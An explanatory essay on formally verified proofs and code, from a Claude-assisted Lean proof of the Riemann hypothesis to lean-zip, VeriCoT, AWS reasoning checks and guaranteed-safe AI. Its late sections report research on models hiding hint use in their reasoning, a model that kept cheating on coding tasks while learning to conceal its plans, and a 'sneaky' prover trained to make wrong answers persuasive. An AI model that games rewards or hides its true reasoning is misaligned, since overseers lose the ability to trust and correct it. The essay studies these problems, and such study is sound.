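Sutherland's log covers all 175,187 files. The Mathlib files that came with the proof were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, so nobody had altered the definition of the zeta function. A text search found no `sorry`, no added axioms and no shortcuts around the kernel. A second build, in a sandbox cut off from the network and the rest of the machine, produced an exported proof identical to the first. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors,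 according to Techno-Science (2026).

Every independent checker reads an export rather than the source code. Everyone who compiled the library obtained the same export, so a check of that file applies to all their copies.

The volunteers found that some checkers that come with a newer version of Lean could not read the older export format. One file also compiled slightly differently each time, but this did not change the proof.

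### Matching the theorem to the statement

A library of this size could contain a theorem called `RiemannHypothesis` that was unrelated to Mathlib's definition. To rule this out, the community wrote a separate file containing only the statement and importing only Mathlib. Two programs, comparator and a comparison mode of con-leche, then compared that statement with the theorem at the end of Alpöge's library, and both found an exact match. Con-leche also matched the library's four other main theorems, which concern the generalized hypothesis.

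### Checking the proof

All five theorems depend only on Lean's three main axioms. Because soundness bugs had turned up in Lean only months earlier, volunteers ran several checkers. The table combines the results that Maier and Head Topics take from Sutherland's log:

| Checker | What it checked | Result by 22 November |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | each file in turn | accepted |
| Lean's official kernel | the full export | still running |
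| lean4lean | each file in turn | accepted |
| nanoda | the full export | accepted in 27 minutes 42 seconds |
| con-leche | the full export | accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds |
| con-ron | the full export | accepted |
| comparator, kernel stages | the main theorem | still running |

Five files at first exceeded lean4lean's limit on the number of calculation steps, and passed once Sutherland raised it.

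The joint statement appeared before the two unfinished runs ended. menow.fr dates it to 13:55 on 21 November and notes that Sutherland's log still listed checks in progress more than a day later. Yet the statement lists the official kernel among the programs that had checked the export. The communities may have relied on another volunteer's run, or counted the file-by-file check. The full comparator run on Robin's inequality had also finished, and since that inequality depends on Alpöge's theorem, the run must have checked the theorem's proof too. The missing results are therefore a small gap, though Buzzard had said he was waiting for comparator.

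Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if every checker had an unnoticed bug. That is nearly right, but the theorem could also have been stated incorrectly. The checkers are also not equally independent, since lean4lean includes code copied from the official kernel. Con-leche and con-ron provide stronger evidence because they have soundness proofs, which rely on set theory.

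The independent checks matter more here than they did for Fermat's Last Theorem, where Buzzard could recognize the mathematics of a known proof in the code. Nobody could judge 17 million lines of unfamiliar argument that way within a day. Some of Alpöge's code also uses tactics that skip checks in Lean's front end, leaving only the kernel to catch a mistake. A soundness bug can let through a bad proof of a true statement, so the checks are needed even though most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis.

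### Six weeks and three minutes

The timeline in Alpöge's note covers 41 days, or about 59,000 minutes. Nanoda checked the result in about 1/2,100 of that time, and con-leche in about 1/18,000. Cole similarly spent three years of Sundays finding his factorization, which can be checked with a single multiplication.

These ratios understate the work of checking, because someone must first compile the library, running every tactic in the code, to produce an export. Anthropic's Fermat proof is about three quarters as long and was already slow to compile, so compiling this one probably took far more computing than the fastest checks. The official kernel also needs many hours to check the full export. The times also depend on the machine and how many processors it uses at once.

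A fairer comparison counts the whole day between the release and the joint statement, when people compiled the code, compared the statements and ran most of the checkers. Even then, checking took about one fortieth as long as the search. This leaves out the years people spent writing Mathlib and the checkers, but the next proof can use them too. It also leaves out how many copies of Claude worked on the search. If there were many, the difference in computing time would be even larger.

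### Which generalized hypothesis

Alpöge's four other theorems concern Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function. One of them is

1 − 1/3^s + 1/5^s − 1/7^s + …,

whose zeros govern how evenly the primes divide into those that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 and those that leave 3. The generalized hypothesis is that every zero of such a function with a real part strictly between 0 and 1 has real part 1/2. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the proof covers every modulus, not only 4, and every Dirichlet character, the pattern of coefficients that defines such a function.

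Mathematicians often use the same name for a hypothesis about much larger families, such as the L-functions of elliptic curves, and Alpöge has not proved that. The difference affects which consequences are now theorems. In 1976 Gary Miller devised a fast test for prime numbers and proved that it never errs if the hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions, which no longer has to be assumed.

Artin's conjecture still depends on an unproved hypothesis. It implies, for example, that for infinitely many primes, the powers of 2 leave every nonzero remainder when divided by the prime. For 5, the remainders are 2, 4, 3 and 1. Christopher Hooley's 1967 proof of the conjecture assumes the Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions, which belong to a broader family. Alpöge expects to extend his method with more time, but a reader who saw only the words "generalized Riemann hypothesis" could easily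 think he had already proved Artin's conjecture.

### A proof that nobody can yet explain

In the note, Alpöge admits to presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics" (quoted in Mint, 2026). The proof draws on many areas of number theory, some outside his specialty. Maier concludes that nobody, including Alpöge, can explain it from beginning to end.

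The 1979 dispute over whether a proof must be surveyable was about a proof whose overall plan people understood. With the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians have to work out both the plan and the details.

People can use a theorem without understanding its proof. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and many are now unconditional. But mathematicians also hoped a proof would connect different fields. Before the verification, Hector Pasten told Scientific American that a proof people understood would complete a partial dictionary between areas of mathematics. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Maynard as being "super excited" about the result but finding it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI.

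Landymore objects that the proof is almost unreadable and impractically long. This is true, and Alpöge largely agrees. He called the Lean code "full of garbage" and said he should have cleaned it up. The objection is to the proof as an explanation, so a reader who needs only the theorem can ignore it. But the lack of an explanation is a serious obstacle for someone who wants to extend the method to elliptic curves, because they first have to find out which steps depend on special properties of Dirichlet L-functions.

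Rubinstein has released a draft exposition of the methods. Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that an unnamed team of mathematicians has compressed the proof to about 76,000 lines. That would be less than half a percent of the original, or about 1,900 printed pages at 40 lines a page. Anthropic's second Fermat proof was one seventh as long as its first, so large reductions are plausible, but one this drastic would probably need a different argument, not just tidier code. The claim is easy to test, because the shorter version must end in the same Mathlib statement and volunteers can run the same checkers on it.

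### A 940-page manuscript

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced another claimed proof, by Alessandro Maria Masullo. Masullo had worked without AI, reportedly for more than a decade, and had shown his work to other mathematicians months earlier. He released the 940-page manuscript early because of Alpöge's announcement and acknowledged that it was incomplete and had gaps.

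Masullo's manuscript is a tiny fraction of the length of Alpöge's 17-million-line proof, yet mathematicians were still working through it after they had verified Alpöge's. They can discuss the manuscript's ideas with its author and perhaps repair the gaps, but they cannot run a program to find out whether it is right.

Verifying Alpöge's theorem does not settle whether Masullo's argument works, since an invalid argument can have a true conclusion. The Riemann hypothesis will still be a theorem if experts find a fatal gap in Masullo's argument. If they can complete the argument, they may have a second proof, one that people can follow.

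### The Clay Institute's rules

The Riemann hypothesis, like the Navier–Stokes problem, is a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute's website still listed it as unsolved on 22 November. The institute will consider awarding the prize only after a solution has been published in a qualifying outlet, at least two years have passed since publication, and mathematicians have generally accepted it.

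International Business Times reported that, by 2 December, the institute had not decided whether Alpöge could receive the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, called the announcement historic but said that the rules came from "a pre-AI era". He added that any award would have to wait until formal verification was complete.

The two-year waiting period gives readers time to find errors, as they did within months of Wiles's first announcement. For Alpöge's proof, the checkers have already done most of that work. The rules on publication and acceptance are harder for him to meet, because they depend on an account that other mathematicians can read and discuss, which 17 million lines of uncommented Lean do not provide. Alpöge plans to write a proper exposition and give talks, and the two years begin only once a qualifying outlet publishes the work.

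## Machine arguments about programs and about the world

The Riemann hypothesis is about numbers, so people can state it fully in a few lines of Lean. Much of what people ask machines to get right is harder to state. A program has to handle files from unknown sources, and an argument about tax or medicine depends on facts that no mathematical library contains. Formal checking still covers some subjects outside mathematics, and it has gone furthest with programs. A programming language defines what each instruction does, so people can prove theorems about a program much as they prove theorems about numbers.

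### A verified compression library

Many programs use zlib, a library written in C, to compress data and restore it later. Early in 2026 Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organization that develops Lean, had Claude rewrite it in Lean. de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, explains that Claude first wrote a readable version, which passed zlib's existing tests, and then proved theorems about it. A faster version, with a proof that it matches the readable one, was still in progress. With shorter names, and with the size limit written as a power of two, the main theorem is:

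```lean
theorem roundtrip (input : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (small : input.size < 2 ^ 30) :
    decompressSingle (compress input level) = .ok input
```

Here `input` is any sequence of bytes, and `level` is a setting that trades speed against compression. The assumption `small` limits the data to less than one gibibyte (1,073,741,824 bytes). Within that limit, compressing the data and then decompressing the result always succeeds and returns the original. Testing could not establish this, since there are more than 10^240 possible inputs of just 100 bytes.

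According to de Moura, the limit on data size comes from the way Claude built the proof, not from compression itself. Claude used a technique called fuel, which allows a program only a fixed number of steps before it gives up. This makes it easy to prove in Lean that the program always stops. Limiting the size of the data guarantees that the program finishes before it runs out of steps. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed the limit.

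In a talk in March, de Moura described the code as proved correct "for every possible input", which overlooks the limit. Slides that Lean (2026) published in June contain a later version of the theorem, which lets the user choose a maximum output size and holds for any data no larger than that. The user can set the maximum as high as necessary, so the theorem no longer has a fixed limit.

De Moura also writes that Claude worked with minimal human guidance, but in an interview with The Peterman Post he recalls that Morrison gave it "a very complicated prompt". The prompt is relevant to judging Claude's ability, but it doesn't affect whether the proof is valid.

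### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem would still be true if `compress` and `decompressSingle` both returned their input unchanged, although nothing would get any smaller. It does not require `compress` to produce the standard zlib format, which other programs have to be able to read. It also does not specify what `decompressSingle` does with a file that `compress` did not produce, such as a damaged or malicious one.

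Claude's code is not so perverse, and it comes with further theorems about the inner stages of compression. But the evidence that it follows the standard format is largely from the old test suite. The theorem means what its authors intended, unlike the mistranslated Erdős problems, but users need more from a compression library than the theorem covers.

Some requirements are also easy to forget. De Moura gives the example of an encryption library that takes slightly longer for some secret keys than for others, so an attacker can learn about the key by timing the library. A theorem about the library's output would not reveal this leak, because the output is correct. Someone has to think of timing and add it to the specification.

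One way to get a fuller specification is to start with a slow program that is obviously right. De Moura wrote three lines that apply a function to every item in a tree. An AI system then wrote a faster program and a proof that it always gives the same result, about 70 lines in all. Readers who want to know what the fast program returns need to read only the three lines. This method requires a simple version that everyone agrees on, which is more likely to exist for a tree operation than for a web browser.

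### Two faults outside the proof

In April, Kiran Gopinathan, who later reduced the false Collatz disproof to a short proof of `False`, used Claude to attack the new library, lean-zip. He describes the experiment on his blog, kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. He first deleted the theorems and documentation, in case Claude stopped looking for bugs after reading that the code had a proof. Claude relied mainly on fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to find any that make it fail. In about 19 hours, 16 fuzzing programs ran the code 105,823,818 times. They found no memory errors in the verified code, but they found two faults outside it.

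The first was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. An archive's header gives the size of the compressed data that follows. Lean-zip tried to allocate that much memory without comparing the figure with the size of the file. A 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) therefore crashed the program. The standard unzip program checks the figure first.

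The second fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n, using the extra 24 for its own records. But a 64-bit computer can count only to 2^64 − 1 before starting again from 0, so if n is 2^64 − 1, the sum comes out as 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes and copies in all the available file data, overwriting whatever comes next in memory. Attackers can sometimes use such an overflow to take control of a program. The release notes for version 4.29.1, published on 14 April, include a fix (Lean, 2026).

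The same unchecked number in an archive's header could trigger either fault. Checking it would have protected lean-zip from both, but other Lean programs would still have had the runtime's error.

Neither fault contradicts the theorem, which concerns two functions, `compress` and `decompressSingle`. The code that reads archives is not part of either function, and no theorem covered it. Both functions do rely on the runtime whenever they run, but in Lean's logic a function only relates inputs to outputs, and there is no memory to overflow. The theorem establishes what the two functions return if the computer carries them out as written. A runtime bug casts doubt on whether the computer does so, whereas a kernel bug would cast doubt on the theorem itself.

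The verified code's clean fuzzing result is impressive, but the proof may explain little of it. Fuzzing mostly detects crashes and memory errors, and Lean, like other memory-safe languages, prevents most of these even in unproved code. The C library zlib lacks that protection, and its website, *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library*, lists a function that could write up to 8 megabytes past the end of a 32-kilobyte buffer. A careful rewrite in any memory-safe language would have removed that danger. The theorem rules out a separate failure, in which a user compresses a file and later gets back a different one.

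Amazon combines proofs with tests for Cedar, its language for rules about who may access what. de Moura reports that the proofs concern a model of Cedar written in Lean, while the product is written in Rust. Every night about 100 million random tests compare the two, and Amazon releases a version only if its proofs and tests are up to date. Only the tests can detect a difference between the model and the product, and they can miss one.

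### Translating an argument into logic

A language model that answers a question about tax or medicine usually writes out its reasoning first, in a passage called a chain of thought. The reasoning is in ordinary prose, so no kernel can check it, but a second program can try to translate each step into logic and give the result to a solver. These solvers resemble the SAT solvers used in the Pythagorean triples proof, but they can also handle numbers and general rules.

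Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, describe such a system and illustrate it with a question about benefits. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. According to the rules, a child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies. Does Charlie qualify in 2023? The model's reasoning has four steps:

| Step | Translation, slightly simplified | Premise that supports it |
|---|---|---|
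| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob | birthYear(Charlie) = 2005, and Bob is a parent Charlie lives with | the same facts, from the question |
| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 | age(Charlie, 2023) ≤ 18 | common sense: age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x) |
| A child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies | for every x, if age(x, 2023) ≤ 18 and x lives with a parent, x qualifies | the rules, which allow any age under 21 |
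| Charlie qualifies | qualifies(Charlie) | none needed |

The solver tests a step by searching for a case in which the step is false but everything accepted so far is true. For the second step, it searches for a case in which Charlie is over 18. The common-sense premise limits his age to 2023 − 2005 = 18, so no such case exists, and the step follows.

If the solver finds such a situation, VeriCoT asks a language model for premises that would make the step follow, taken from the question, the documents or common sense. A step fails if it is ungrounded (the model finds no suitable premise), if it contradicts what VeriCoT has already accepted, or if VeriCoT cannot translate it.

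The example also shows how much a solver's result depends on details of the translation. Feng and colleagues write that if the model had claimed Charlie was at most 15, their system would report a contradiction. But the common-sense premise sets only an upper limit on his age, so he could be 12, and a solver would find the claim unsupported, not contradictory. To get a contradiction, someone would have to add the common-sense lower limit, that a person born in 2005 is at least 17 in 2023.

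Another problem is that a language model supplying premises can make any step from A to B valid by adding the premise "if A then B". Given the premise "everyone called Charlie qualifies", for example, the solver would accept the conclusion above. VeriCoT can therefore optionally ask another language model whether each premise is acceptable. In tests on tax questions, this model accepted 83.9 percent of the common-sense premises, but the solver does not check whether those judgments were right.

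### What a passing verdict is worth

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on reasoning by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, about three kinds of questions:

| Questions | Reasoning that passed | Correct answers when it passed | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, puzzles with stated rules | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| SARA, tax law | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |
| BioASQ, biomedical research | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |

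Passing is strong evidence of a correct answer on the puzzles, whose rules are almost logical formulas already. On biomedical questions, it raises the chance of a correct answer by only three percentage points. Failing is even less informative there. The published figures imply that the answers were still correct in about 80 percent of the biomedical cases that failed, compared with 61 percent for the puzzles. These percentages measure only whether the final answer was right, not whether the reasoning was sound.

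When Claude received the solver's objections and revised its reasoning, the share of its reasoning that passed rose for all three kinds of questions. For the puzzles, it rose from 45 to about 60 percent, but the share of correct answers fell from 76 to about 74 percent, so a higher pass rate is not by itself a sign of better answers. On the other two kinds of questions, Claude's accuracy rose a little in some versions of the test.

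### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells a related product for checking chatbots. A customer uploads a document containing rules, and a language model turns it into formal rules and a list of variables. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives the examples `isFullTime`, for an employee's status, and `tenureMonths`, for length of service. After the customer reviews and tests the result, a language model translates each of the chatbot's answers into values for these variables, and the software checks those values against the rules.

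Suppose a company grants parental leave to full-time staff after 12 months, and its chatbot tells a full-time employee that she qualifies after eight months. The translation sets `isFullTime` to true and `tenureMonths` to 8. The rule requires at least 12, so the claim that she qualifies contradicts it. The product reports the contradiction, and the customer's own software can then block or rewrite the answer.

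In *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024), AWS promised "a verifiable proof" that an answer is accurate. In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), it offered "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that answers follow the customer's rules. AWS also advertised a verification accuracy of up to 99 percent, which is the vendor's own best-case figure.

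AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* warns that a verdict of "valid" covers only what the variables capture. Its example is a student who writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If one variable records whether the student has a note but none records whether it is genuine, the product may find the claim valid. The page adds that accuracy depends on how well a language model translates the text. A proof that the translated answer follows the translated rules therefore guarantees less than a proof that the answer is accurate.

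### Checking the translation

A wrong translation can easily get the right verdict from a solver. "There is a number greater than 5" and "there is a number less than 5" are both true, so checking only the verdict would miss a reversed inequality sign. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) collected 950 machine translations that gave the same verdict as a reference translation, and 260 of them were not logically equivalent to it. Some of the 260 may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous text, since the comparison treats one translation as correct. Even so, matching verdicts are weak evidence of a faithful translation.

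Singh and colleagues used the solver to label translations as correct or incorrect, then trained a language model on the labels. The trained model is given only the original text and a new translation, and estimates how likely the translation is to be right. Their test measures how often the model ranks a correct translation above an incorrect one, so a perfect score is 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The model scored 0.961. Nearly a third of the test items used problems whose text had appeared in training, but the model still scored 0.955 on the rest. Asking for several translations and trusting the most common answer scored 0.863. On a smaller set, translating back into prose and comparing the result with the original scored only 0.578. People also use back-translation to check Lean statements, and this low score is a reason not to rely on it alone.

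Another approach is to look for ambiguity in the original text. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a system that translates requirements for medical-device software several times and compares the results. For example, an alarm might be required to sound "if the pump stops or the pressure rises and the battery is low". A stopped pump with a full battery sets off the alarm on one reading but not on the other. If independent translations differ on such a case, an engineer should rewrite the sentence. Agreement is less informative, because every translation may contain the same misreading.

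In June 2026 AWS added a tool of this sort to its own product. *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes how the tool rewrites variable descriptions when translations are often ambiguous. All three methods should make mistakes less common, but each still relies on language models to interpret ordinary language, and no solver can confirm that the interpretation is correct.

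### What drove the answer

Even with a perfect translation, VeriCoT would check only the argument the model wrote, which may have had little to do with how the model reached its answer. Suppose the question about Charlie had come with the note "the answer is yes", and the model had taken its answer from the note. It could still write the four steps above, and VeriCoT would pass them.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and other researchers at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39 percent. In another experiment, they trained models on tasks where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The models learned to follow the hint in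 more than 99 percent of cases, but in most of the tasks they mentioned it less than 2 percent of the time.

Later in 2025 the evaluation group METR published *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, which gives a more favorable view of these results. Models can follow a simple hint without writing anything down, but when METR used hints that took several steps to work out, the models nearly always wrote the steps. Written reasoning therefore seems most reliable when the task is too hard to do without it. This is encouraging for detecting whether a model is planning something complicated, but less so for checking whether a loan officer's AI assistant used an applicant's name in its assessment.

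Training can also make the reasoning less informative. Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied a model that cheated on programming tasks and often stated its plan to cheat in its reasoning. When they penalized it for writing such plans, it eventually learned to keep cheating without mentioning them. A company could cause the same problem by accident if it trains a model to produce reasoning that passes a check.

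How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to know. The four steps about Charlie are a good reason to believe that he qualifies, whatever made the model write them, just as a Lean proof is valid however a machine found it. But someone who wants to rely on the model's future answers needs to know whether it follows the rules or the hints. This also matters when an argument leaves room for judgment. Equally good arguments may support hiring either of two candidates, and checking the one the model wrote does not reveal why it chose that candidate.

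### Training models to be easy to check

An argument can also be correct but too hard for its readers to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Yining Chen and colleagues at OpenAI found that training a model only to get correct answers to school mathematics problems made its solutions harder to check. People with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes when judging these solutions as when judging the model's solutions from before the training.

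Their remedy uses a strong model, the prover, and a much weaker one, the verifier. In its helpful role, the prover earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In its sneaky role, it earns one for wrong solutions that do. The verifier then trains to tell the two kinds apart. Over several rounds of this, the verifier became harder to fool. People also became better at judging the helpful solutions, although no person took part in the training. But training for readability left the prover solving fewer problems than a model trained only for correct answers.

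The names recall the interactive proofs of the 1980s, but those had a theorem limiting the chance that a dishonest prover succeeds. No such theorem covers this verifier. People became worse at judging the sneaky solutions as training went on, so the process that makes good arguments clearer can also make bad ones more persuasive. The experiment also used problems with known answers, so the researchers could tell which solutions to reward, but most questions about the world do not have known answers to check against.

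### Premises without agreed axioms

In mathematics, where nearly everyone accepts the same few axioms, it is reasonable to require a machine to derive its reasoning from them. Some people think that a machine's reasoning on any subject is transparent only if it is derived from axioms, but there are no agreed axioms for where someone lives, which drug works better or what a tax law means. A derivation about such things has to start from premises that people may doubt, and even if every step is valid, the conclusion is open to the same doubt.

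In the 1960s, the philosopher Ernest Adams showed how uncertain the conclusion of a valid argument can be when its premises are uncertain. If the conclusion is false, at least one premise must be false, so the chance that the conclusion is false is no greater than the sum of the chances that each premise is false. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that Charlie's birth year is wrong, a 5 percent chance that he has moved out, and a 2 percent chance that VeriCoT has misread the rules. The chance that he does not qualify is then at most 8 percent. With ten premises, each with a 10 percent chance of being false, the limit is 100 percent, so the derivation no longer guarantees any minimum probability that the conclusion is true.

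To reduce the doubt about Charlie, someone has to look at his birth certificate or ask Bob, because more logic would not help. These checks are transparent, since anyone with access to the records can repeat them, yet they involve no derivation. The same is true of repeating an experiment or comparing a quotation with its source. Transparency about facts therefore does not require derivation from axioms.

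VeriCoT can still make an argument more transparent. The original reasoning about Charlie does not mention that a person's age is at most the difference between two years, and a reader might not notice that it relies on this. Once VeriCoT has listed the premises, the reader can decide which ones need checking. Listing them may be the most useful thing such a system does, even when its verdict is weak evidence of whether the answer is right. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they can prove the translated conclusion follows from the premises, but cannot guarantee that the premises are true.

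### Formal guarantees for AI systems

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose using proofs to make AI itself safe. Their system has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the AI will stay within the specification if the world model is right.

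A robot truck in a warehouse is a small example. The world model is that its brakes slow it by at least 3 meters per second every second and that its sensors detect any obstacle 2 meters ahead. The specification is that it never hits a stationary obstacle. A truck that brakes from speed v at rate a needs v²/(2a) meters to stop. If the AI driving the truck never exceeds 3 meters per second and brakes as soon as the sensors detect something, the truck stops within 9/6 = 1.5 meters, half a meter short of the obstacle. This holds however complicated the AI is, because a simple program can enforce the speed limit and the braking.

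The case for this approach is strongest for AI systems that people cannot test adequately. A capable system might behave well in every test and differently afterwards, whereas a proof covers every situation the world model allows. People also do not have to understand how the AI works, because it can supply a proof with its plan, much as language models already write proofs in Lean. Stanford's *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that AI agents have made formal methods a practical way to oversee AI. The zlib proof supports the claim that agents have reduced the effort required, because writing such proofs used to take specialists a great deal of time.

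In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) objects that proofs apply only to a model of the world. If oil spills on the warehouse floor, the truck may slow by only 1 meter per second every second. It then needs 4.5 meters to stop and hits the obstacle, even though the proof contains no mistake. Dickson thinks nobody can build a good enough model, or measure the starting conditions precisely enough, for the threats people worry about most, such as an AI that helps to create a disease.

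Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees that can include probabilities, and world models that allow for what their designers do not know. For example, an engineer could assume that the brakes slow the truck by only 1 meter per second every second, and limit its speed to 2 meters per second so that it would stop in exactly 2 meters. Engineers already design bridges this way, but they know from long experience how bridges fail. They have no comparable experience with AI systems more capable than the people checking them. Dickson's objection is therefore hard to answer for a model of a human body or a society, though much easier for a model of a truck.

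It has the least force when the system to be controlled is software. One theorem about Cedar is that if any rule forbids a request, Cedar denies it, even if other rules permit it. An AI agent that can reach a company's files only through Cedar has to obey such rules, however it reasons, and proving this requires no model of human bodies or warehouse floors. The guarantee holds only if Cedar's Rust code matches the model of Cedar used in the proof and the agent has no other way to reach the files. Administrators also have to decide what to forbid. De Moura asks who should decide what "correct" means for a medical device or a voting system, and concedes that writing the specification formally does not answer this, though it lets everyone see what the designers chose.
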